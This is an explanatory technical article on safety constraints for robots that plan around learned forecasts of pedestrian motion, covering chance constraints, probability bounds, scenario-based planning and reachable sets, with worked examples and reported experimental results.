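# Pessimistic safety constraints for robots that plan with learned forecasts of other agents' motion

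## Planning with uncertain forecasts of other people's motion

A pessimistic safety constraint is a rule in a robot's motion planner that assumes the risk of collision is at the high end of what the evidence allows. Engineers use such rules in delivery robots, self-driving cars and other machines that move among people, because these machines must choose a path before anyone knows where the people will be. The planner uses forecasts of where each person will be at each of the next few time steps. A forecast can be a single point per step or a probability distribution. The predictor is the model that produces forecasts from observed motion, and is now usually a neural network. Forecasts often miss by about the width of a person's body, and the safety constraint determines how much room the robot leaves for this error.

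### From sensing to replanning

The robot repeats a short cycle many times a second. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that runs on a four-legged robot. A laser scanner and a camera locate nearby people ten times a second, and tracking software links the detections into a history for each person. The predictor uses each person's last 8 positions to forecast their next 12. The planner then searches for a sequence of velocity commands that makes progress and keeps clear of the forecast positions. The robot executes only the first command, then repeats the cycle with fresh observations.

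Planning a short sequence of actions, executing the first and planning again is called model predictive control (MPC). Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, attribute its wide use to the way it puts the robot's dynamics, its safety constraints and its changing objectives into one optimisation problem. A basic version looks like this:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{H}\|p_k-g\|^2+\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\|u_k\|^2$$

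subject to

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\qquad u_k\in U,\qquad \|p_k-\hat y_{k,j}\|\ \ge\ r+m .$$

The first sum is the goal cost, which grows with the distance between the robot's position p at step k and the goal g. The second sum, with weight λ, penalizes large commands u. The function f describes how the robot's state x (position, heading, speed) responds to a command, and U is the set of commands that the motors can deliver. The last condition, the clearance constraint, keeps the robot's centre at least r + m from the forecast position ŷ of every person j at every step k up to the horizon H. Here r is the sum of the robot's and the person's radii, and m is a safety margin for prediction error.

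A robot's dynamics matter for safety as much as its clearance does. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that a robot can have space around it but be unable to avoid a collision because it is moving too fast or facing the wrong way. The same problem arises at the end of the planning horizon, since a four-second plan may keep the robot clear of everyone but leave it in a state where neither braking nor steering can prevent a collision.

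### Why an exact forecast is unsafe

Suppose the planner treats each forecast as exact and sets m to zero. The goal cost favours the shortest path, so when a person stands near that path, the best plan typically passes them at a distance of exactly r. If the person is slightly nearer than forecast, the robot and the person touch. This happens almost half the time when forecast errors are small compared with the bodies and equally likely in every direction.

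Forecast errors are substantial in practice. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) tested several predictors on recordings of real pedestrians, forecasting 4.8 seconds ahead. At three of the four recording sites, the average error ranged from 0.23 to 0.78 m and the error at the final step from 0.44 to 1.46 m. Errors were far larger at the fourth site, where training data were scarce.

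The forecast improves as the person comes closer, so replanning corrects some of this, but not all. In *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, Nayak and Eskandarian (2025) ran one planner with point forecasts and then with forecasts that included their uncertainty. With point forecasts, the minimum distance to a pedestrian was −0.14 m, an overlap. With uncertainty included, it was 0.92 m, and the trip took 20 seconds instead of 17.2. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so the comparison is more an illustration than a reliable measurement of the effect.

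In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison in a simulated Y-shaped corridor. Among 9 pedestrians, their planner reached its goal in 85% of runs with bare forecasts and in 93% when each forecast carried a calibrated estimate of its spread, meaning one rescaled to fit held-out data. Among 12 pedestrians the figures were 88% and 92%, and among 3 there was no difference. Uncalibrated estimates made almost no difference in the denser crowds, with success rates of 86% among 9 pedestrians and 88% among 12. Bare forecasts were still much better than none, since a planner that ignored future motion completed only 65% of its runs among 12 pedestrians.

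### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some forecast error comes from randomness in people's motion, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. In an example from *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a pedestrian at a crosswalk may cross or continue along the pavement. Even someone with a fixed destination varies in pace and path. More training data will help a model describe this randomness better but will not remove it.

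The rest of the uncertainty is epistemic: it comes from what the predictor has never learned, and suitable data can reduce it. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that meets a construction site with a layout absent from its training data.

Nayak and Eskandarian separate the two with an ensemble: three networks that start from different random weights and learn the same task. Network i returns a mean position μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², and the total variance of the combined forecast is

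$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\text{average of }\sigma_i^2}_{\text{randomness}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of }\mu_i}_{\text{ignorance}} .$$

If all three networks report a standard deviation of 0.3 m but place the person at 0, 0.3 and 0.6 m from some line, the average of their variances is 0.09 m² and the variance of their mean positions is 0.06 m². The combined standard deviation is therefore about 0.39 m, which is larger than each network's own because the networks disagree. The method cannot detect errors that all the networks share, which can happen when they have the same training data.

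The distinction matters because a designer can measure randomness from recordings, whereas ignorance concerns cases the recordings lack. A useful check is coverage, the share of cases in which the true position falls inside the prediction region. This region is a set around the forecast meant to contain the true position with a stated probability. For an ideal two-dimensional Gaussian forecast, the regions at one, two and three standard deviations should contain 39%, 86% and 99% of true positions. (The usual 68% for one standard deviation applies only in one dimension.) Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues found that a standard predictor was overconfident at the site with little data, where its regions contained only about 67% of true positions at two standard deviations and 82% at three.

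They also built a training objective to correct this. With it, one predictor's stated and actual coverage differed on average by about 6 percentage points when training and test data came from the same sites, and by about 15 when the test site was new. This kind of difference between the behaviour in the data and the behaviour the robot encounters is called distribution shift, and it is the main threat to any guarantee based on past data.

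### Risk over a trip and risk at each step

Once forecasts are probability distributions, zero risk is usually out of reach, since a Gaussian gives some probability to every position. The designer instead chooses a risk level δ, the probability of a safety violation that is acceptable, and imposes a chance constraint. Let Cₖ be the event that the robot collides with anyone at step k. For a trip of T steps the constraint is

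$$P(C_1\cup C_2\cup\dots\cup C_T)\ \le\ \delta .$$

Many planners impose something easier to compute:

$$P(C_k)\ \le\ \delta\quad\text{for each step } k .$$

The risk over a whole plan can be much higher than the risk at each step. For example, suppose a plan has 20 steps and the risk at each is at the limit, δ = 5%. If one misjudged pedestrian accounts for the risk at every step, the risk over the whole plan may be no more than 5%. If the steps are independent, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Depending on how the risks at different steps are related, it can be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

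de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, measured the gap in simulation. They gave a planner a 5% limit for each step and each pedestrian, over plans of 20 steps (4 seconds). Among 4 pedestrians the planner kept to the limit at each step, yet the collision probability of a whole plan reached 12.7%. Among 8 pedestrians it reached 23.1%, partly because a separate limit for each person also fails to cap the risk of hitting any of them.

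One fix is to divide δ among all the steps and people. This keeps the total risk within δ, because the probability that at least one event occurs never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities. But the sum overstates the risk, so a planner that relies on it can reject workable paths, as *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) warns. Among the 8 pedestrians, the divided limit kept the risk of a plan to at most 0.16%, where 5% was allowed, and trips took 18.3 seconds on average. De Groot and colleagues also built a planner that constrains the risk of the whole plan directly, and its trips averaged 15.6 seconds.

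The waste comes from counting one accident several times. If a plan has a 1% chance that the robot runs into someone and overlaps with them for five consecutive steps, the stepwise probabilities add up to 5%, although the chance of any collision is still 1%. The sum is the expected number of violations, here 0.05, and a summed constraint limits that number, as *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) makes explicit. *CC-VPSTO* (2024) instead treats the whole trajectory as unsafe once it has one collision, so later collisions add no risk.

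Even a 5% limit on the risk of each whole plan does not limit the risk of the trip to 5%. The planner of de Groot and colleagues replans every 50 milliseconds, so a trip consists of the first moments of hundreds of plans. The planner's guarantee also holds only for the predicted distribution of motion. In the simulations with mobile robots, the planner had the true distribution, which no robot among real people has.

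### Where pessimism can enter

A designer can add caution to the formulas above in several places. Nobody can compute the collision probability exactly in a realistic scene, so the planner can use an upper bound instead. It can replace the forecast ŷ with worse motion than predicted, such as a pedestrian turning towards the robot. It can enlarge the margin m, for instance by conformal prediction, which sizes prediction regions from past errors without assuming a particular error distribution. It can also act on the high end of a risk estimate from a network trained on experience.

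These choices can overlap. For example, a planner that assumes worst-case motion and then adds a margin sized for ordinary forecast errors counts some of the same error twice. Caution beyond what the risk level requires is called conservatism, and it leads to blocked paths, detours, delays and unfinished tasks. At the extreme, the robot finds no acceptable path and stops, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

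### A gap between two people

A small example is enough to compare these methods' calculations. Two people stand with their centres 2.5 m apart, at (0, 1.25) and (0, −1.25) in metres. The robot must pass between them, travelling from left to right along the horizontal axis. Its radius is 0.35 m and each person's is 0.25 m, the values that Guo and colleagues use, so the combined radius r is 0.6 m. The forecast is that both people will stay where they are, and its error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 m along each axis.

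That corresponds to an average error of about 0.38 m, towards the lower end of what Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues measured at their three better sites, so the scene is fairly favourable to the robot. The remaining questions are how large m can be before the gap closes and how much risk is left if the robot goes through.

### How experiments measure safety and cost

Most experiments send a robot or a simulated robot on many runs and report some of the following:

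- Collision rate: the share of runs with at least one collision.
- Completion rate: the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal within the time limit. Many papers call it the success rate.
- Travel time: the time from start to goal.
- Minimum distance: the closest approach to any person during a run. Measured between surfaces, a negative value means an overlap.
- Coverage, as defined above, which grades the forecasts and not the trip.

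*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) includes the first four, along with a count of failures to make progress. Details vary between papers. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) reports collisions with people, collisions with objects, and timeouts separately, so readers can see why a run failed.

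A collision rate is hard to interpret without a completion rate, because a robot that never leaves its starting point will rarely hit anyone. Guo and colleagues tested several planners with 8 simulated pedestrians walking towards the robot. An earlier planner that adjusts its margins by conformal prediction had few collisions but completed 0% of its runs. Its average time was 102 seconds, compared with 39 for their own planner, which completed 90%. A planner that mostly reacted to people's current positions collided in every run. Each figure comes from ten runs, and Guo and colleagues had adapted the rival planners to their own software. Even if a planner has no collisions in ten runs, its true collision rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

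Travel time can mislead in a similar way. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, average it over successful runs only, as do Xue and colleagues. In the Y-shaped corridor with 12 pedestrians, the planner without forecasts averaged 8.8 seconds and the planner with calibrated forecasts averaged 12.0. But the planner without forecasts completed 65% of its runs, compared with 92% for the other. Its completed runs were also shorter, averaging 6.0 m compared with 8.2 m, probably because it finished the easy trips and failed on the long ones.

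Good coverage does not guarantee that a robot will complete its trips either. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues compared their training objective with the standard objective across sixteen combinations of predictor and site. Their objective made the stated probabilities more accurate in fifteen combinations, but the completion rate rose in ten, fell in five and stayed the same in one.

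## Upper bounds on the probability of collision

A planner with a chance constraint must estimate the probability that each candidate plan ends in a collision. Computing this probability exactly takes far too long, so most planners compute an upper bound with a simple formula and keep it within the risk level δ. The true risk is then also within δ, provided the forecast distribution is right. Because the bound overestimates the risk, the robot gives up space and time to avoid risk that does not exist.

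### Why the exact value takes too long

For one person at one time step, the collision probability is the integral of the forecast density over a disc of radius r around the robot. This integral has no elementary formula even for a Gaussian forecast, but a computer can approximate it quickly. The integral is harder to compute for long shapes such as cars. *U-OBCA* (2026), a planner for vehicles, also uses an approximation because the collision probability has no explicit formula.

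The risk of a whole plan is a much larger calculation. The probability of getting through all T steps safely is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{T} P(\text{no collision at step } k \mid \text{no collision before step } k).$$

Each factor depends on everything before it. If the robot has just passed close to someone without touching them, that person was probably not much nearer than forecast, which changes the distribution of their position at the next step. As a single integral, the calculation has two dimensions for every person at every step, so two people and 20 steps give 80 dimensions. De Groot and colleagues consider exact evaluation intractable in almost all applications.

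Simulation gives a good estimate of the probability of collision, but it is slow. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, Patil and Tanaka (2021) simulated each plan 100,000 times and counted the collisions, which took 47 seconds per plan on a laptop. The planner of de Groot and colleagues must replan every 50 milliseconds.

### Boole's inequality

Let C(k,j) be the event that the robot collides with person j at step k. For any two events A and B,

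$$P(A\cup B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\cap B)\ \le\ P(A)+P(B).$$

Adding the remaining events one at a time gives Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one event occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities. It is also no less than the largest of them, because "some collision occurs" includes every particular collision. The true risk of the plan therefore lies in a range:

$$\max_{k,j}P(C_{k,j})\ \le\ P\Big(\bigcup_{k,j}C_{k,j}\Big)\ \le\ \sum_{k,j}P(C_{k,j}).$$

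Neither bound assumes that the events are independent. The sum is exact if at most one of the collisions can happen in a run. The largest term is exact if every run with a collision has one at the riskiest step.

Forecast errors tend to persist, so the risk from any one person is nearer the lower end of its possible range. Someone who is half a metre closer than forecast at one step will probably still be about that much closer 0.2 seconds later. Summing over steps therefore overestimates the risk by a lot. Summing over people overestimates it only slightly when each risk is small, because hitting one person and hitting another are mostly separate accidents. Boole's inequality is still popular, and *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) lists five earlier methods that rely on it.

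### From a probability to a distance

With a Gaussian forecast, the limit on each step and person becomes a safety margin. Let p be the robot's position, y the person's true position, ŷ the forecast, and a the unit vector from ŷ to p. If the robot and the person collide, the distance between p and y is less than r, so the component of p − y along a is also less than r. The second condition is easier to handle because it replaces the disc of collision positions with a half-plane that contains it.

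The distance along a is Gaussian. Its mean is the distance from the robot to the forecast, and its standard deviation σₐ is the spread of the forecast in that direction. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

$$P(C)\ \le\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\|p-\hat y\|}{\sigma_a}\right).$$

The right-hand side is at most γ, the share of the risk allowed for this step and person, exactly when

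$$\|p-\hat y\|\ \ge\ r+z\,\sigma_a,\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma).$$

This is the clearance constraint of the basic planner with a margin m = zσₐ. Nayak and Eskandarian use the same conversion, as does the Gaussian planner that de Groot and colleagues used as a baseline. The computer looks up z in advance, so the constraint adds almost no computation during planning.

The half-plane also makes the formula overestimate the collision probability somewhat. With r = 0.6 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m, a robot 1.25 m from a forecast position has a collision probability of just under 1%, but the formula gives 1.5%.

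### The two-person gap, solved

In the scene from the previous section, two people stand 2.5 m apart and the robot is trying to pass between them. Suppose the designer accepts a 5% risk over a plan of 20 steps. With two people there are 40 step-person pairs, and splitting the risk equally gives each pair 0.125%. The multiplier z is then 3.02 and the margin is 3.02 × 0.3 = 0.91 m. The robot's centre must stay 1.51 m from each forecast position, which requires a gap of about 3.0 m, so the robot cannot pass.

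If the designer instead allows a 5% collision risk for every pair, z drops to 1.64, the margin to 0.49 m and the required gap to 2.2 m. The robot goes through, but the trip no longer has a 5% guarantee. The 40 limits add up to 200%, so Boole's inequality gives no useful bound. Even if each person's error stayed constant for the whole plan, so that each person posed only one chance of a collision, the risk in a 2.2 m gap would be about 10%.

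Suppose again that each person stands somewhat off the forecast position and stays there. Under this assumption, the equal split rejects a path that meets the 5% requirement. The path runs straight down the middle of the 2.5 m gap, and a robot following it touches someone only if that person is at least 0.65 m closer to the path than forecast. The probability of this is 1.5% for each person and 3.0% for the two combined.

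### If the forecast is not Gaussian

A limit of 0.125% corresponds to one event in 800 cases, and few predictors are reliable that far into the tail. The overconfident predictor that Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested was already unreliable at three standard deviations. A cautious designer might therefore rely only on the mean and the variance.

Cantelli's inequality does this. For any random variable X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any positive k,

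$$P(X\le \mu-k\sigma)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

Let t be any nonnegative number. If X is at least kσ below its mean μ, then (μ − X + tσ)² is at least (k + t)²σ². The expected value of this square is (1 + t²)σ², so by Markov's inequality the probability that X is that far below its mean is at most (1 + t²)/(k + t)². Choosing t = 1/k minimizes this bound, which becomes 1/(1 + k²).

To reach 0.125%, k must be the square root of 799, or about 28.3. The margin grows from 0.91 m to about 8.5 m, and the two people would have to stand 18 m apart.

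| Rule for a 5% risk | Multiplier | Margin | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 5% for each pair (no guarantee for the plan) | 1.64 | 0.49 m | 2.2 m |
| Exact risk, if each person's error stays constant | 1.95 | 0.59 m | 2.4 m |
| Gaussian, 5% split over 40 pairs | 3.02 | 0.91 m | 3.0 m |
| Cantelli, 5% split over 40 pairs | 28.3 | 8.5 m | 18 m |

Cantelli's inequality cannot be improved without more information about the distribution, because some distribution with two possible values reaches the bound exactly. Pedestrians' errors are distributed very differently, so nearly all of the extra margin is unnecessary. Cantelli's margin would be only 1.3 m if each pair were allowed a 5% probability of collision, but applying Boole's inequality divides that 5% by 40, and the margin grows fastest at such small probabilities. Margins sized from recorded errors avoid both the Gaussian assumption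 and Cantelli's excessive margins.

### Unequal shares of the risk

Boole's inequality requires only that the shares add up to at most δ. A planner can therefore give large shares to the few steps where the robot is close to someone and almost nothing to the rest. De Groot and colleagues credit Ono and Williams (2008) with a planner that adjusts the shares while holding their total fixed. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) allocates the risk while the controller runs. Equal shares are still used, for example in *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026), because they are simpler.

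In the two-person scene, if the robot moves at 1 m/s and each step lasts 0.2 seconds, nine of the 20 steps account for almost all the risk. The best possible allocation reduces the required gap from 3.0 m to about 2.7 m, which is still more than the actual gap of 2.5 m. At 2.5 m, the half-plane formula gives risks that add up to about 14% over all pairs, so no division of a 5% budget can cover them.

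That 14% also depends on how often the planner checks positions, which is an arbitrary choice. If it checked every 0.1 seconds, the sum would roughly double, although the robot and the people would move exactly as before.

### Subtracting the double counts

Patil and Tanaka reduce this waste with inequalities that take account of pairs of events. The simplest counts a collision at step k only if the robot was clear at step k − 1. Every run with a collision has a first one, so this still counts each such run at least once. For a single person it gives

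$$P\Big(\bigcup_k C_k\Big)\ \le\ \sum_k P(C_k)-\sum_k P(C_{k-1}\cap C_k).$$

In the five-step example from the previous section, Boole's sum is 5%. The new formula subtracts the four overlaps between neighbouring steps, which are 1% each, and gives the correct probability of 1%. Hunter's inequality generalises this to overlaps between any two steps. It subtracts the set of overlaps with the largest total, provided the links between steps form no loops.

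If the errors stay constant in the two-person scene, the formula reduces the bound from about 14% to about 4%. That is within the 5% limit, so the robot may go through.

Patil and Tanaka tested the bounds on 100 plans in random layouts with fixed obstacles. The uncertainty concerned the robot's own position, but the inequalities hold for any events. Compared with the 100,000 simulated runs, Boole's bound had an average error of 40.6 percentage points, the simple formula above 10.3 and Hunter's bound 8.6. Boole's bound took 0.01 seconds to compute, the simple formula 0.18 seconds and Hunter's bound 2.4 seconds. The code was unoptimised, but all these times except Boole's exceed a 50-millisecond planning cycle.

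The formula also needs the probability of colliding at two successive steps, which depends on how the errors at those steps are related. A predictor that outputs a separate distribution for each step does not describe that relationship. If a designer assumes that the errors are independent, these joint probabilities are almost zero and the result is again close to Boole's sum.

*Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2022) examines another weakness of checking positions only at separate time steps. A robot can hit an obstacle between two steps, so Boole's sum may even understate the real risk. In another 100 plans, the average risk was 27%. With the coarsest time steps, Boole's sum was 14 percentage points too low on average and was at least as high as the simulated risk in only 28% of plans. With the finest steps, it was at least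 as high in every plan, but it averaged more than 300%, which is useless as a probability.

Their remedy treats the robot's deviation from its path as Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The probability that such a walk crosses a line at some time during an interval is twice the probability that it is beyond the line at the end. The method uses this to calculate the risk for each whole segment of the path, then subtracts overlaps between neighbouring segments. The resulting bound was never too low and was 28 percentage points too high on average. It is much better than Boole's sum at fine time steps, but still overstates the risk by a factor of two.

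### Sampled futures instead of formulas

Scenario optimisation avoids adding up probabilities. De Groot and colleagues use it in Safe Horizon MPC, the planner that limits the risk of a whole plan. In each planning cycle, the planner samples S futures from the forecast, each containing a path for every person over the full four seconds. The plan must avoid the people in all of these futures, except for a few outliers that the method may discard. A future in which the robot would overlap with someone for five steps counts only once, because each sample is a whole future.

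The guarantee depends on how many of the sampled futures influenced the plan. Usually only a few extreme ones do, and removing any of the others would leave the plan unchanged. If n is the number that mattered, counting any discarded outliers, the risk of the plan is at most

$$\epsilon(n)=1-\left(\frac{\beta}{S\binom{S}{n}}\right)^{\frac{1}{S-n}}$$

except with probability β, the chance of an unlucky draw.

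The reasoning resembles a test on fresh data. The n influential futures determine the plan, and the other S − n are a test that it passed. A plan with a true risk above ε would pass with probability less than (1 − ε)^(S − n). The calculation multiplies this bound by the number of ways to choose the n influential futures, and by S because n could take many values. Setting the product equal to β gives the formula.

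For a risk of 5%, β = 1% and at most 9 influential futures, the planner needs 1,237 samples. Handling thousands of constraints one by one would be too slow, so the software first reduces them to a polygon with at most 20 sides for each step. It tracks the influential futures during optimisation. If their number exceeds the limit, it returns an earlier solution that was within the limit, or slows the robot down if there is none.

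The plans still used less risk than the designers allowed. Among 8 simulated pedestrians, the riskiest plan had a collision probability of 1.28%, well below the 5% limit. Under the divided Gaussian limit, the highest risk was one eighth of that, and trips were slower.

The advantage was smaller when each pedestrian had a 2.5% chance at every step of turning diagonally to cross. Safe Horizon MPC averaged 18.0 seconds per trip and the Gaussian planner with the divided limit averaged 18.6, a small difference given how much the trips varied. Safe Horizon MPC had 3 collisions and the Gaussian planner had none. The collisions in these tests happened when a pedestrian began to cross towards the robot. The forecast changed suddenly, the planner found no feasible plan, and the robot froze. Sampling kept the computation fast, at 29 milliseconds on average compared with 148 for the Gaussian planner,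 which needed separate constraints for each of 21 possible turning times.

The confidence statement also applies to each plan separately. A robot that replans 20 times a second makes about 300 plans in a 15-second trip, so with β = 1% the guarantee allows about three of them to exceed the 5% limit.

### Replaying recorded pedestrians

The samples in Safe Horizon MPC come from a predictor, so the guarantee fails if the predictor is wrong. *Probabilistic Motion Planning and Prediction via Partitioned Scenario Replay* (De Groot, Sridharan and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings of real people instead. The software stores each observed path with its context, such as the person's recent velocities. A clustering algorithm groups recordings with similar contexts into partitions of at least S recordings each. When the robot meets someone, it finds the matching partition and plans around S of the paths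 in it, shifted to the person's current position and heading.

The theorem applies the scenario bound to each partition. If the recordings are independent and drawn from the same distribution as the behaviour the robot will encounter, it bounds the real collision risk, not just the risk under a model. The bound holds on average over everyone whose context falls in the partition, so a particular person may pose a higher risk. More data allow narrower partitions, which make the forecasts tighter and the plans faster.

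During the 45-minute trial, a wheeled robot drove from corner to corner of a room while pedestrians walked from one side to the other, and a marker-based system tracked everyone's position. The robot started without any recordings. By the end, its partitions distinguished regular walking, fast walking and setting off from a standstill. The paper shows three encounters, in which the robot passed between two people, passed in front of them, and avoided one who turned towards it.

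This shows that the method runs on a real robot, but it is weak evidence of safety. The designers set the risk level at 25%, which required only 101 recordings per partition. By the formula above, a 5% level would need about 780. They give no collision rate and no comparison with another planner. The independence assumption is also doubtful. They saved a path every ten steps to keep the samples independent, but ten steps last at most one second and each path covers three, so consecutive recordings of a person share most of their motion.

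### Several risk levels at once

When a planner is more cautious than its risk limit requires, a designer can loosen the limit, but the right amount of loosening changes from scene to scene. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) runs three scenario planners in parallel, with limits of 5%, 10% and 20% on the collision risk at each step. The software then estimates the risk of the finished plans, starting with the one from the 20% planner. It executes the first plan whose estimated risk is below 5%, and brakes as hard as possible if none qualifies.

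They ran 100 simulations of each planner in several settings, including one with 10 pedestrians who might turn and cross. A temporary freeze is a standstill of more than two seconds.

| Planner | Highest estimated risk | Trip time | Temporary freezes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% limit | 2.3% | 18.3 s | 13% | 1% |
| 10% limit | 7.2% | 17.8 s | 12% | 6% |
| 20% limit | 14.0% | 15.9 s | 8% | 8% |
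| All three in parallel | 4.5% | 16.1 s | 6% | 2% |

The combined planner was almost as fast as the 20% planner and collided far less often. It had 2 collisions and the 5% planner had 1, too few to show which of the two collides less often. With 6 pedestrians who kept their direction, the combined planner left 6% of tasks incomplete, compared with 13% for the 5% planner. The robot trial was a single run past two crossing pedestrians. It took 7.8 seconds, and the highest estimated risk was 4.2%. The robot used the 20% planner's plan 94% of the time.

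However, the estimated risk is the largest collision probability for any single step and person. For a whole plan, this is the lower end of the range given by Boole's inequality, so a plan that passes the 5% test can have a much higher total risk, as in the earlier simulations by de Groot and colleagues. Planners that widen their forecasts when people behave unexpectedly have the same limitation if they bound only the largest of these probabilities. The planner was also too slow in the simulations, where a full cycle took 75 milliseconds on average but the robot needed a new command every 50 milliseconds.

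### Fast estimates, and what wide forecasts do to them

Some of the same researchers have since estimated the probability of collision directly instead of bounding it. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) builds on a planning method that tries hundreds of random variations of the previous plan and averages them, giving the most weight to those that score best. For each variation, the robot uses random sampling to estimate the probability of hitting anyone at each step. This handles several people jointly and works with forecast distributions of any shape, but it still treats each step separately.

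*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) reports tests of that planner in a simulated corridor, with at least 100 runs per setting. In the densest crowd, with 9 people crossing and 9 passing, that planner completed 50% of its runs, and a version without any risk estimate completed 48%. The paper's own planner, which also accounts for uncertainty about the robot's position, completed 78%.

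They then made the uncertainty estimates deliberately too wide or too narrow. Wide forecasts of the pedestrians and a narrow estimate of the robot's position gave the highest completion rate in the densest crowd, 95%, though trips were slow. When both were too wide, the completion rate fell to 67%, the robot drove faster, and its average estimated risk halved from 1.6% to 0.8%. Serfling and colleagues call this probability dilution. A wider distribution puts less probability on any one spot, including the spot where the robot will be.

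Their results suggest that the estimate of the robot's own position caused most of the drop in completion. Widening that estimate also cut completion from 88% to 47% when the pedestrian forecasts were too narrow. In all four combinations, the estimated risk was well below the share of time steps in which the robot overlapped with someone, which was 4% to 5%. It is unclear how strictly the planner enforced its limit, because one formula in the paper implies a maximum risk of 5%, while another implies that the planner rejects only plans with a risk above 95%.

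In the two-person scene, if the forecast of a person's position is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3 m, and the robot is 1.25 m from the forecast position, integrating over the disc gives a collision probability of only 1.8%. A planner with a 5% limit for each step would let the robot continue. The half-plane formula gives 41%. Because it crudely overestimates the collision area, its margin zσₐ keeps growing as the forecast becomes less certain, which makes the robot more careful.

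## Pessimistic forecasts of how others will move

A bound on the collision probability is only as reliable as the forecast used to calculate it. If a predictor gives almost no probability to a pedestrian turning towards the robot, the planner will calculate a low risk, however carefully it bounds that risk. Designers can address this by making the forecast pessimistic. The most pessimistic forecasts cover every motion a person could make within set physical limits. Less pessimistic ones widen only when a person behaves unexpectedly, or give extra weight to motions that would lead to worse outcomes for the robot.

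### Everywhere a person could be

An agent's reachable set contains every position it could occupy at a given time, given its current state and stated limits on its speed or acceleration. A robot that keeps out of the set cannot hit the agent, whatever the agent does within those limits. Computing the set requires neither probabilities nor a trained predictor.

Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, compute such sets for self-driving cars. They model a pedestrian as a point that can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit a. Let y₀ be the person's current position and v₀ their velocity. Someone who keeps that velocity will be at y₀ + v₀t after t seconds, and someone who accelerates steadily at the limit will be ½at² away from there. The reachable positions therefore form a growing disc:

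$$\|y-(y_0+v_0t)\|\ \le\ \tfrac12\,a\,t^2 .$$

With an acceleration limit of 1 m/s², the radius is 0.5 m after one second, 2 m after two and 4.5 m after three. An error in the measured position adds a fixed amount to the radius, and an error of 0.1 m/s in the measured velocity adds another 0.1 m every second.

A speed limit eventually slows the growth. Someone who accelerates from a standstill at 1 m/s² reaches 2 m/s after two seconds. If 2 m/s is the limit, they can cover 4 m in three seconds instead of 4.5 m.

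Koschi and colleagues limit acceleration to 0.6 m/s² and speed to 2 m/s, roughly the speed at which people start to run. *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments* (Liu, Roehm and colleagues, 2017) uses the same values for robots among pedestrians. It compares its sets with a simpler assumption from safety standards, that a person may move at full speed in any direction at any moment.

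| Assumption | Radius after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration up to 0.6 m/s² | 0.3 m | 1.2 m | 2.7 m |
| Acceleration up to 1 m/s² | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 4.5 m |
| Up to 2 m/s in any direction | 2.0 m | 4.0 m | 6.0 m |

With an acceleration limit, the disc also moves along with the person. For someone walking at 1.4 m/s, the disc for one second from now is centred 1.4 m ahead of their current position. A robot can therefore follow close behind, which the full-speed assumption rules out.

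The growth soon rules out passing between the two standing people in the earlier example. With an acceleration limit of 1 m/s² and a combined radius of 0.6 m, they must be 2.2 m apart for the robot to be between them in one second, 5.2 m apart for two seconds, and 10.2 m apart for three. They are 2.5 m apart, so a robot that needs more than about 1.1 seconds to reach the gap cannot plan to go through it. Even a robot already in the gap has no safe four-second plan, because it covers 4 m in that time at 1 m/s, while either person could cover 6 m and catch up with it.

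Planners that use reachable sets therefore look only a short way ahead. Liu and colleagues require the robot to be able to stop before anyone could reach it, and stopping takes less than 1.6 seconds. This does not prevent a person from walking into the stopped robot, and in simulation the robot still averaged only 0.15 m/s against a dense oncoming crowd.

### How often people leave the set

The guarantee covers only people who stay within the limits. Liu and colleagues checked how often pedestrians stay inside the set, using recordings of 420 pedestrians on a Zurich street and looking up to 1.6 seconds ahead. The person stayed inside in 98.8% of 20,084 test cases. In 229 of the 241 failures the person was moving faster than 2 m/s, and in the other 12 they changed direction too quickly.

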